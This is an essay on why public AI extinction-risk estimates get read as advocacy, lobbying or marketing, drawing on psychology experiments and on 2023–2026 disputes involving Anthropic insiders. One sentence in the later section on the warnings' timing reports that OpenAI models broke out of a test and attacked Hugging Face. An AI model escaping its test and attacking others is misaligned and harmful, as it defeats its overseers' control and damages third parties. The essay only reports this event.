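
| Who predicts a win | Victories this person must have seen | Listener's estimate that the team wins its next match |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own fan | at least 3 of 10 | 63% |
| A neutral spectator | at least 5 of 10 | 71% |
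| A fan of the rival team | at least 7 of 10 | 79% |

A listener who thought all three were objective would answer 71% every time. If she thought the fan's wishes would lead him to predict a win whatever he saw, she would learn nothing from his prediction.

To see whether people reason like this, Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman told 120 participants about a student who had watched the last ten matches between two college soccer teams and then bet £100 on one of them. Depending on the group, the student supported the team he bet on, supported its opponent, or didn't care who won. As the model predicts, participants thought the team more likely to win when a neutral student had bet on it than when its own fan had (a difference of 0.80 standard deviations), and more likely still when the opponent's fan had (another 0.67).

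The student kept the bet secret from his friends, so he couldn't have been showing off his loyalty or trying to influence anyone, and he had £100 to lose. Public estimates of AI risk, by contrast, come with no stake, and the speaker knows that people are listening. The experiment therefore supports only a claim about suspected wishes, and doesn't show how much listeners trust someone they suspect of trying to influence them. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) takes up that broader problem and notes that researchers still have a poor understanding of how people guard against an adviser's motives.

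Trusting wishful people less can be rational. *God and the Girl*, a work of philosophy, describes a case in which Diane knows only that Tom and Peter disagree about whether Mary is in love with Tom, and that Tom is more likely to have a wish that matches his belief. She should bet on Peter, because his judgment is less likely to be biased. But the argument assumes that Diane doesn't know what evidence either man has. If Tom shows her Mary's letters, she should take them into account. Many AI forecasters publish their reasoning at length, so a listener who dismisses a forecast because of a supposed wish ignores evidence that Diane didn't have. Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman similarly note that their participants, who learned little from the fan who bet on his own team, missed a chance to learn something if he had in fact judged the matches fairly.

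### Working back from the forecast to the wish

So far the listener has known what the speaker wants. In a preference inference, the listener has to work that out from the forecast. Bayes' rule applies here too, and it helps explain why Stavrova's participants made strong inferences about elections and weak ones about terrorism.

Suppose a listener thinks that forecasters who want an outcome call it "likely" 70% of the time, and that other forecasters do so 40% of the time. She also thinks half of all forecasters want the outcome, as she might in a close election. Out of 1,000 forecasters, 350 of the 500 who want it would call it likely, as would 200 of the 500 who don't. So when she hears "likely", the chance that the speaker wants the outcome is 350 out of 550, or 64%.

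If only 1% of the 1,000 forecasters want an outcome, seven of those ten call it likely, and so do 396 of the other 990. The chance that a speaker who says "likely" wants the outcome is then 7 out of 403, or about 1.7%. The listener has the same theory about wishful thinking as before and hears the same word, but now almost everyone who says it doesn't want the outcome.

The next table adds an outcome that nearly everyone wants, and what the listener should think when a forecaster says "unlikely" instead.

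| Forecasters who want the outcome | Chance that the speaker wants it, after "likely" | After "unlikely" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 33% | 30 points |
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 1.2 points |
| 99% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 1.4 points |

The last column is closest to what Stavrova measured, because she compared people who predicted an event with people who didn't. As in her second experiment, the difference is large for outcomes of mixed desirability and tiny at both extremes. Her participants rated how *much* someone wanted an event, while the table covers *whether* someone wants it, so only the pattern of results can be compared, not the numbers.

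The listener's conclusion depends on how much more often people call an outcome likely when they want it than when they don't. If people called an outcome they wanted likely 45% of the time instead of 70%, a listener's 50% estimate that the forecaster wants it would rise only to 53%. Consistent with this, Stavrova also found that participants made weaker inferences about events where wishes and forecasts were only weakly related, even after she allowed for how desirable the events were. They behaved roughly as if they were using both rates, as Bayes' rule requires, though they surely weren't doing the calculation.

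### When the bearer of bad news seems to want it

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) found in eleven experiments that people dislike those who bring them bad news, even when the messengers obviously had nothing to do with it. *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes one of these experiments, in which people could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who heard from a research assistant that they had guessed wrong thought she had wanted them to.

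The messenger had no control over the headline and no obvious reason to care. Participants seem to have inferred a hostile wish from the bad news alone. John and colleagues think people do this partly to make sense of chance, since a bad outcome is easier to accept if somebody wanted it. Their participants also disliked messengers more when the bad news was unexpected.

For most of the public, a 10% chance of human extinction is both bad news and a surprise. Some listeners might therefore feel that the forecaster is somehow in favor of the catastrophe, even if they would never say so when asked. But the effect should be weaker here than in the experiments, where participants had already lost their 50 cents, because people who hear a forecast can still hope the event won't happen. A research assistant could also conceivably want to save her lab some money, whereas it is close to absurd to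 think that a forecaster wants everyone to die, including himself.

In the same research, people disliked messengers less when they learned that the messengers meant well. Jack's stated preference left only mild doubts, and those were about how strongly he felt. These findings suggest that an AI researcher who says plainly that she dreads the outcome she forecasts will remove some of the suspicion, though perhaps not all.

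### Extinction and arrival dates

No one appears to have published a direct replication of Stavrova's experiments, and applying them to AI requires extrapolation. Her participants were Dutch psychology students, four-fifths of them women, and American online workers, and they judged strangers from a sentence or two. An AI forecaster has an employer, a record of public statements and usually a long argument. Listeners who know about these will probably rely less on the forecast itself to infer what the forecaster wants. But someone who sees only a name and a number in a headline is in much the same position as Stavrova's participants.

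Her forecasters also gave no percentages. They said whether they thought an event would happen, or called its chances very good or very slim. By that standard, a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance is predicting it won't happen. Listeners don't seem to hear it that way, presumably because they compare the 10% with the far lower number they had in mind. The calculation above still works if "likely" means "likelier than most people think", but nobody has measured how listeners infer wishes from percentages.

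With those reservations, few listeners should conclude that a forecaster wants human extinction. Even if 1% of forecasters wanted it, which seems far too high, they would have to be 99 times as likely as everyone else to give a particular forecast for that forecast to make the wish as likely as not. Listeners who believe in wishful thinking should find forecasts of extinction more convincing, because a researcher who dreads extinction and still gives it a 10% chance must have seen evidence strong enough to overcome her hopes. A listener who distrusts her needs some other reason, such as a suspicion that she wants a policy adopted or profits from the alarm.

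Arrival dates are different, because people disagree about whether they want advanced AI soon. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 38% of AI researchers favored faster progress. Suppose a listener assumes that the same share of forecasters want superhuman AI to come early and, as before, that those who want an outcome have a 70% chance of predicting it, compared with 40% for the rest. Hearing "superhuman AI will probably arrive next year" then raises the chance that the speaker wants this from 38% to about 52%.

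That inference would be reasonable only if people who want early AI are more likely than others to predict it. This may be false among AI forecasters, since people who fear that superhuman AI will arrive soon are more likely to join the field. Suppose that 60% of forecasters who don't want early AI predict it, compared with 40% of those who want it. Hearing a forecast of early AI should then lower the listener's estimate of the chance that the forecaster wants it, from 38% to 29%. Stavrova's participants never clearly made this kind of adjustment, even for events where their own wishes and forecasts pointed in opposite directions. If listeners treat AI timelines the same way, they will mistake some of the most worried forecasters for people who want early AI.

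How far listeners go wrong depends on what they already know about the speaker. Under the original assumptions, a listener who is 90% sure that a startup founder wants superhuman AI early will be 94% sure after hearing him predict that it will come early. If she gives a 5% chance that a campaigner for a pause wants it early, the same prediction from him will raise that to about 8%. The forecast shifts her estimate most when she has no idea what the speaker wants, as when she reads an unfamiliar researcher's predicted date in a headline.

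## Why a probability of catastrophe is heard as a call for action

Hardly anyone wants human extinction, so listeners who hear "10%" seldom conclude that the speaker hopes for it. But they can still ask why the speaker chose to say it, since people keep most of the small probabilities they believe in to themselves. If a colleague says during a meeting that there is a 10% chance the ceiling will come down, the others look up and move their chairs because they assume she spoke to get them to act. A public estimate of AI risk invites the same reasoning, though the action may be regulating an industry. Listeners here are guessing what the forecaster wants people to do, whereas Stavrova asked her participants what forecasters wanted to happen.

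### From a public number to a policy

Suppose a listener believes that six in ten experts who want AI regulated publicly put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, and that one in ten other experts do. She doesn't know whether a particular expert wants regulation, so she starts at 50%. Out of 1,000 experts, 300 of the 500 who want regulation would give that estimate, and so would 50 of the other 500. After hearing the expert give it, she should put the chance that the expert wants regulation at 300 out of 350, or 86%.

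Hearing the number multiplies the listener's odds that the speaker wants regulation by six, whatever they were before. A listener who began at 20% would end at 60%. The same multiplication would still leave it very unlikely that the speaker wants extinction, because far fewer people want that than want regulation.

Under these assumptions, experts can't hide their politics from her by keeping quiet. Of the 650 who don't say "10% or more", 200 want regulation, so her estimate of the chance that any one of them wants it falls from 50% to 31%.

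The rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Given these rates, the listener reasons well, but she learns only what the speaker probably wants, not whether the speaker believes the number. Here is one way the same 350 statements could come about.

| | Want regulation | Don't want regulation |
|---|---|---|
| All experts | 500 | 500 |
| Believe the risk is 10% or more | 400 | 100 |
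| Believe it and say so in public | 300 | 50 |

All 350 speakers in this table are sincere. Experts who believe the risk is high mostly want regulation, perhaps because of that belief, and experts who want regulation are also more willing to speak up (three in four, against one in two). A listener is therefore right to think that a speaker probably wants regulation, but would be wrong to conclude that the speaker inflated the number to get it. Even if 60 of the 300 speakers who want regulation didn't believe their own figure, they would make up only 17% of all speakers.

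People who read the estimate as advocacy are partly right. An expert's desire for regulation can explain why she published her estimate without explaining why it is 10%.

### What a choice of wording gives away

A speaker who has decided to give an estimate must still choose how to word it. "There is a 10% chance that humanity dies out this century" and "there is a 90% chance that humanity survives the century" express the same belief, but they sound as if they came from different people. A lecture by the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025), *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, uses the example of a 20% chance of a new pandemic within ten years, which sounds alarming, although it implies a more reassuring 80% chance of no pandemic.

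For decades, psychologists generally thought it irrational to react differently to two such descriptions. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, argue that it can be perfectly rational, because a listener never receives a bare fact. She receives a fact that somebody has chosen to put in a certain way. Suppose a speaker can choose between two equivalent wordings, A and B, and is more likely to choose A when some condition C holds:

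P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

Then C is more probable after the listener hears A than after she hears B:

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Listeners draw the same kind of inference as in the regulation example, but from the speaker's choice of wording rather than the decision to speak. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

In one experiment, people rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had the reverse. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of people whose die had one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of people whose die had five. People tended to mention whichever color had come up more often than expected.

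Listeners are sensitive to this habit. In other experiments, people poured water from a full glass into an empty one and were then asked to set out either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to set out the glass that had started full. Questionnaires afterward showed they hadn't realized what the experiment was about.

The speaker's wording about the die revealed what she thought was normal, not that she wanted it to land on black. Similarly, someone who says "a 10% chance of extinction" probably finds 10% high, compared with what she would expect of a new technology or what she thinks her audience expects. A listener can reasonably infer this without assuming she has a policy in mind.

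The way people describe an option can also reveal whether they prefer it. In an experiment that Sher and McKenzie describe as preliminary, participants read about two programs to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Participants said which they preferred and then described both to an imaginary committee that would make the decision, without being asked to persuade it. Of those who preferred the certain program, 81% described its result as lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

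If half of all speakers preferred each program, a committee member who heard "200 people will be saved" could raise their estimate of the chance that the speaker preferred the certain program from 50% to 63%. The wording is evidence of the speaker's preference, but much weaker evidence than in the regulation example, where the figure was 86%.

Sher and McKenzie's *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006) uses the term "implicit recommendations" for what favorable and unfavorable descriptions convey. In one case, participants had to describe a research team to a supervisor by its success rate or its failure rate. They chose the success rate much more often for a brilliant team than for an incompetent one with the same record, so a supervisor would have been right to take that wording as praise.

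### Words that point toward an event

Everyday probability words direct attention to one outcome more strongly than numbers do. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews research on this property, called directionality. "Possible" and "a chance" direct attention to the event happening, while "doubtful" and "uncertain" direct it to the event not happening, even when people think the words stand for similar probabilities. Researchers can find a phrase's direction by asking people to finish a sentence. People tend to complete "It is possible that she will win, because ..." with her strengths and "It is uncertain that she will win, because ..." with her opponent's.

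Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed how such phrases work as advice. Their participants read about a woman with migraines who was considering a new and controversial treatment. Nearly all of those who read that there was "some possibility" it would help said they would advise her to try it, compared with only a third of those who read that this was "quite uncertain". People understood both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%. Among participants who saw only a number, 58% were in favor of the treatment.

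Listeners sometimes care more about the direction of a forecast than about its probability. In an early test, Teigen presented one forecaster who called it "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and another who called it "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Yet when Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20, two-thirds of them said the first forecaster had been more right.

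An AI researcher who says "10%" instead of "a real possibility" may still sound like a campaigner, despite what the migraine study might suggest. Numbers also draw attention to one outcome, though less clearly than words do. People who finished the sentence "The team has an X% chance of success, because ..." usually gave reasons for success, and even at 30% they did so about half the time. When the outcome was bad, most people gave reasons why it would happen even at lower probabilities than that. So "a 10% chance of extinction" probably makes listeners think about how extinction could happen, and not about the 90% chance that it won't.

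Thinking about a danger doesn't always make people more concerned. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments on climate projections for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, 802 people in the UK each read one version of a projection attributed to the United Nations' climate panel, which said that warming reaching 3°C was "unlikely", had "a small probability", or had a probability of 10–33%. The number and "a small probability" drew attention to the chance that this would happen, and "unlikely" to the chance that it wouldn't, but the experiment detected no difference in concern between the groups. In another experiment, with 873 people, wording that pointed toward a temperature rise did leave people more concerned than wording that pointed away from it. Neither result shows whether people thought the scientists wanted a policy.

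A forecaster who chooses the reassuring wording may also seem to be taking a side. In another of these experiments, 48% of participants thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% when the scientist spoke of "a small possibility", although they took both phrases to mean a probability of around 20%. An AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could truthfully call it unlikely, but if listeners react in the same way, many will think she is arguing against the people who are worried.

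Listeners may also later judge a forecaster by advice she never gave. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), 601 Canadians and Americans imagined consulting a financial advisor about a stock. In the low-forecast conditions, the advisor said that a large rise was "unlikely" or had "about a 25% chance". Participants found "unlikely" clearer as a recommendation than as a probability, and the reverse was true of the number. They then read that they had followed the forecast by not buying, and learned what had happened to the stock.

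Participants found the advisor who had given the number more credible if the stock had risen, and the one who had said "unlikely" more credible if it had fallen. Across all conditions, an advisor's credibility depended heavily on whether a clear implied recommendation had turned out well. Once Collins and Mandel allowed for this, the accuracy of the stated probability made practically no difference.

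Nobody has repeated this with AI forecasts. If the result carries over, a researcher who gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance would sound to her listeners as if she were calling for a halt to AI development. If the ten years then passed safely without a halt, many of them might decide she was wrong, although she had put the chance of a safe decade at 90%.

### How persuaders choose their words

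People in the experiments so far mostly had nothing to gain from their wording. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) paid people to persuade. In their first study, 251 senders learned the chance that a receiver would draw a red ball from a box. Each sender prepared two messages, one with a number and one with a phrase such as "it is probable", and then said which they would rather send. Depending on the round, the sender was more likely to earn a bonus if the receiver guessed the chance accurately, guessed high or guessed low. Each sender also translated the phrases into numbers, which Thaler and colleagues used to measure how far the phrases differed from the true chance.

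| What earned the sender a bonus | Preferred to send words | Number slanted by more than 3 points | Words slanted by more than 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high guess | 35% | 26% | 49% |
| A low guess | 40% | 26% | 50% |

The last two columns count only messages that departed from the truth in the direction that earned the sender more money. Senders who were rewarded for the receiver's accuracy preferred words just 14% of the time, and 94% of their numbers were within three points of the truth. Thaler and colleagues think that persuaders can excuse a misleading word more easily than a misleading number. If the true chance is 57%, "66%" is a lie, but "probable" is defensible even if it misleads the receiver just as much.

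In their second study, academic researchers described findings from research papers to government policymakers. A briefing from the University of Warwick reports that the researchers chose words 12.5% of the time when accuracy was the goal and 41% of the time when persuasion was. Policymakers who heard from a researcher with an incentive to exaggerate predicted effects 22% larger.

These results make a plain number slight evidence that the speaker is honest. If a listener starts out thinking a speaker is equally likely to be an honest informant or a persuader who wants a high guess, the red-ball figures imply that a message in words raises the chance of a persuader from 50% to 71%, while a number lowers it to 43%. A campaigner who only wanted to alarm people might do better with "a very real danger" than with "10%".

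The comparison with AI is imperfect because red-ball senders could see roughly what the true chance was, so they knew when they were lying. An AI forecaster has no true figure to look at. If her honest opinion is somewhere between 5% and 20%, she can say 15% instead of 10% without feeling dishonest. Giving a range can also make it easier to exaggerate without lying. Another 249 senders chose between a number and a ten-point range, and the share who preferred the range rose from 22% when they were paid for accuracy to 51% when they were paid for a high guess. Honest people also use ranges, as the 22% shows, and someone who is unsure about AI has better reason to do so than a sender looking at a box of balls.

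AI forecasters can also choose which event to estimate. The hypothetical forecaster with several meanings of p(doom) could truthfully publish 4.5% for extinction within ten years, or 30% for an AI takeover if someone builds superintelligence. She will prefer the second figure if she wants to alarm people and the first if she wants to calm them. Either would be easy to defend, like calling a 57% chance "probable". A listener trying to work out her aim may therefore learn more from the event she picked than from the number, though she may also have picked it because a journalist asked about it.

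A higher number may also make the speaker seem more credible. Bagchi and Ince found in *How Do Predictions Affect Accuracy Perceptions* that people judged a prediction more accurate when it gave a higher probability, because they inferred that the forecaster had analyzed the information in more depth. They also considered the forecaster more reliable. The inference is poor because, in a match that can't end in a draw, a 70% chance that the home team wins is the same forecast as a 30% chance that the visitors win, and takes the same amount of work.

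If this carries over to AI, someone who gives catastrophe a 90% chance will seem to have studied the matter more thoroughly than someone who gives it 10%. A 90% estimate may also make listeners more suspicious of the speaker's motives, and it isn't known which reaction would be stronger.

Listeners who suspect a motive may still correct for it badly. In the red-ball study, Thaler and colleagues told half of the receivers what their sender stood to gain. These receivers still adjusted too little, and would have done better to shift all their guesses further from the direction the sender was paid to push. People who dismiss an AI estimate as a sales pitch may be correcting too much, but the experiment gives no reason to think that listeners are too suspicious in general.

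### What advocacy costs a scientist

Many scientists assume the public will stop trusting them if it sees them as advocates. In Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, John Kotcher, a communication researcher who had worked at the US National Academy of Sciences, describes strong pressure within science to avoid anything that looks like advocacy. Kotcher and colleagues tested the assumption about trust in a randomized experiment published in 2017.

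*Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, published in The Conversation, describes an experiment from the summer of 2014 in which more than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The post had six versions, ranging from a plain report of a scientific finding to support for a particular policy. Participants found Wilson about equally credible in five of them, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. They found him less credible only when he called for building more nuclear power plants. No version had a detectable effect on trust in climate scientists as a group.

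The nuclear post suggests that the choice of remedy matters more than the act of recommending one. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) followed this up on several topics, comparing scientists who only gave information with scientists who backed an uncontroversial or a controversial solution. Backing a solution made the scientist more credible in some cases and less credible in one. Much of the effect depended on the scientist's perceived motives, especially whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

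On this evidence, an AI researcher shouldn't lose much credibility just because listeners conclude that she wants regulation. She might lose more if they dislike the regulation she seems to want, and many people may dislike a halt to AI development as they did the nuclear plants. But Wilson differs from many AI forecasters in two ways that could matter a lot. His readers had no reason to think he worked for a company that sold what he was warning about. He also stated his policy openly, while someone who hears only "10%" has to guess the policy and may think the speaker is hiding it. And we can't infer from a single Facebook post by a stranger what years of public campaigning do to a scientist's reputation.

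### The missing experiment

No published experiment or opinion poll appears to isolate how stating a probability affects the way people judge an AI warning. Asking people whether they worry about AI doesn't measure what they think of those who warn about it. Asking whether AI companies exaggerate the dangers comes closer, but the question itself suggests that they might, and the answers can't separate distrust of the companies from a reaction to a number. The complaints that followed Hubinger's post show that some people took his estimate for marketing, but not how many did or whether the same people would have accepted the warning without the "over 10%".

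To find out, an experimenter could describe the same researcher, employer and argument to every participant, and randomly vary whether she says "a 10% chance of extinction", says "a serious risk of extinction" or gives no estimate. Existing research doesn't predict the result. In Collins and Mandel's study, a low number made a recommendation less clear than a word did, so "10%" might sound less like campaigning than "a serious risk". But if listeners believe that mainly campaigners quote such figures, as in the regulation example, they would take the number as a sign that she is one.

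Participants should answer separate questions about whether they think the researcher wants a law, whether she or her employer would gain from the warning, and whether she believes what she said. A single question about trust would mix up these judgments and fail to identify participants who think she both wants a law and believes her warning.

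## When AI insiders' risk estimates were read as lobbying or marketing

In several public disputes since 2023, someone who worked at an AI company, or had just left one, warned of an extreme danger from AI, and critics asked who stood to gain from the warning.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability. According to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the three most cited living AI scientists signed it: Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too.

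Their signatures made the statement easy to attack. A week later Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI startups, published an essay based on the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers benefited because the bans shut down their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation kept new companies out. He was also suspicious of people whose salaries or grants depend on warning about AI.

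Andreessen's argument works even if nobody is lying, because Baptists and bootleggers can want the same law for different reasons. But it doesn't show whether a particular signatory is a Baptist or a bootlegger, and an executive could be both. It also doesn't show whether the danger is real, just as the bootleggers' profits aren't evidence about whether alcohol is harmful. Andreessen had a stake too, since his firm's startups might have had to obey the rules he opposed.

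### The regulatory capture charge

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay on "appropriate fear", arguing that AI systems are more like something grown than something made, and that the people growing them don't fully understand them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, responded on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company or industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

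Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line for people who want to speed AI up. Drawing on years of weighing corporate claims, he judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also cited a different criticism from Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were worried, but thought the company benefited less from fear than from presenting safety as a problem it could solve, because that made building AI look acceptable.

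Sacks repeated his charge in August 2026, after leaving the White House. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes an episode of the podcast Sacks co-hosts in which an investor, Gavin Baker, complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder for AI companies. Sacks's charge and Baker's complaint are consistent only if fear of AI hurts the industry as a whole but helps Anthropic against its competitors.

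Amodei denied this, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading AI companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or training spending, or applied only to the most advanced models. He also doubted that warnings were the main reason for the public's hostility, and said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

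The exemptions are a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush startups, but not to a related charge by Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic wants the government to impose on the whole industry the testing and auditing it already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little and its large competitors more. Anyone can check this by reading a proposed law and working out who would have to change their practices, without guessing whether Amodei is sincere. But even a law written entirely for Anthropic's benefit wouldn't show that its staff had exaggerated the risk.

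### A resignation and a number

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out, but he gave no probability. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race but didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

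The next day, Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and gave his estimate of over 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that he also stressed that the risk from current models was low. He was concerned about superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems helped to build ever more capable successors.

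Other insiders supported them. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for slower development two days before Coxon resigned, according to Nolan.

By September 10 Coxon's post had more than 150 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million. He attributes the difference partly to the public turning against data centers earlier in the year. He also cites research on how repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. So the size of the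 audience isn't evidence that Coxon was right, or that someone had paid for a campaign.

### How people dismissed the warning

Axios reported two readings of Hubinger's post, as a blunder and as fear marketing. They can't both be right, since a blunder hurts the company and marketing is meant to help it. Some people also thought Coxon's resignation was a marketing ploy, according to *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) makes the charge most bluntly, calling existential risk Anthropic's marketing department.

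Much of the suspicion came from the timing. Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list its shares in mid-October. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) notes that people were again being told the problem was especially urgent just as AI companies were about to go public. However, insiders had given similar warnings for years, when no listing was near. There was also another reason for alarm in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Coxon's choice of date set off the events that followed.

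Other critics suspected a campaign by people who worry about AI. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, saw what appeared to be a coordinated effort to publicize the resignation. There was certainly some planning. The developer and blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. This shows that Coxon wanted a large audience, as most people with a warning do. The planning fits a campaign to change policy much better than an advertisement for Anthropic, which he had accused of acting irresponsibly.

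Elon Musk's reaction depended on who was speaking. The Chinese business publication 锦缎 (2026), in *阿莫迪的响指* ("Amodei's Finger Snap"), reports that he called Anthropic researcher Hubinger's extinction warning a "psy op", meaning psychological warfare. A few days later, Amodei called for slower AI development, and Musk said he was right. Musk runs a competing AI company and has put the risk as high as 20%, so he is unlikely to have objected to the size of Hubinger's estimate.

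Some critics did not allege a motive. The political scientist Ian Bremmer questioned Coxon's knowledge rather than his honesty, saying he was surprised that Coxon could be so certain "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic and about three years in the industry. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defense conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could limit the harm.

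Michael also had a stake, having helped lead failed negotiations with Anthropic over limits on military use of its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. If having a stake were enough to dismiss someone's view of AI risk, Michael's view would have to be dismissed as well as Hubinger's.

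### What Anthropic said and did

In its official response, Anthropic described its safeguards as among the strongest in the industry. On September 12 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that companies should make AI more capable at a slower rate. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, setting common commitments for AI companies in democracies, and coordinating with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first of these. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to do the same in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

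The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Coxon had written that a temporary ban on making AI more capable might be necessary, while Amodei's essay said that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. In paddo's view, agreeing with Coxon required no sacrifice from Amodei and let Anthropic stay in control.

The essay gave critics much stronger grounds for suspicion than Hubinger's post had. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he would revise them if they hindered the company. He notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubts that the evaluators could stay independent. He argues that if Anthropic's backers paid them as much as the company's engineers earn, they would depend on the people they were checking, and if they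 earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

锦缎 finds a business purpose in nearly every part of the plan. By its account, Anthropic's growth was slowing, and the rules for companies about to list their shares kept it from defending its finances in public. An essay about the dangers of speed made slowing down look like a choice. Slower progress would also give everyone in the industry a reason to spend less on computing, while resident evaluators would reassure banks and hospitals. The article still accepts that the dangers Amodei described were real. It argues that when competitors all call for a slowdown, the reason is a real danger, the leader's wish to make its lead permanent, or both.

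Albergotti (2026) attributed the call to slow down mainly to business in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, eleven months after vouching for Amodei's sincerity. These judgments are compatible, because a chief executive can honestly fear a technology and still choose the timing and remedy that suit his company.

### Does fear raise the share price?

If warnings of extinction are marketing, they should make an AI company more valuable. The 10% chance of extinction doesn't do this by itself, because it makes every company's future profits less likely to reach anyone and so gives investors no reason to buy or avoid the AI company in particular. The warning's effect on the company's value depends on what else investors conclude from it.

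Investors who hear an insider warn about a company's AI may conclude that the AI is extraordinarily powerful, which would raise the company's value. They may also expect the government to restrict the AI, which would lower the company's value. Suppose investors think the company will be worth $6 trillion if its AI transforms the economy and $1 trillion if it doesn't, and that government restrictions would halve either figure. Before the warning, they put the chance of transformation at 20% and the chance of restrictions at 10%. Afterward, they raise the chance of transformation to 25%. Whether they now value the company more or less than before depends on how much more likely they think restrictions have become.

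| | Chance of transformation | Chance of restrictions | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 20% | 10% | $1.90 trillion |
| After, with little political reaction | 25% | 20% | $2.03 trillion |
| After, with a moderate reaction | 25% | 30% | $1.91 trillion |
| After, with a strong reaction | 25% | 40% | $1.80 trillion |

With these invented figures, the same warning can raise the company's value by about 7% or lower it by about 5%, depending on the political reaction. A company that used fear to sell its shares would be betting that the reaction would be mild.

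Anthropic wasn't yet listed in September, so there was no public share price to show how investors reacted to the warnings. The company was valued at $965 billion in a May funding round and was reportedly seeking a valuation of nearly $2 trillion in September. But its annual revenue pace also grew from $47 billion to $65 billion over the summer, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the warnings contributed to the higher valuation.

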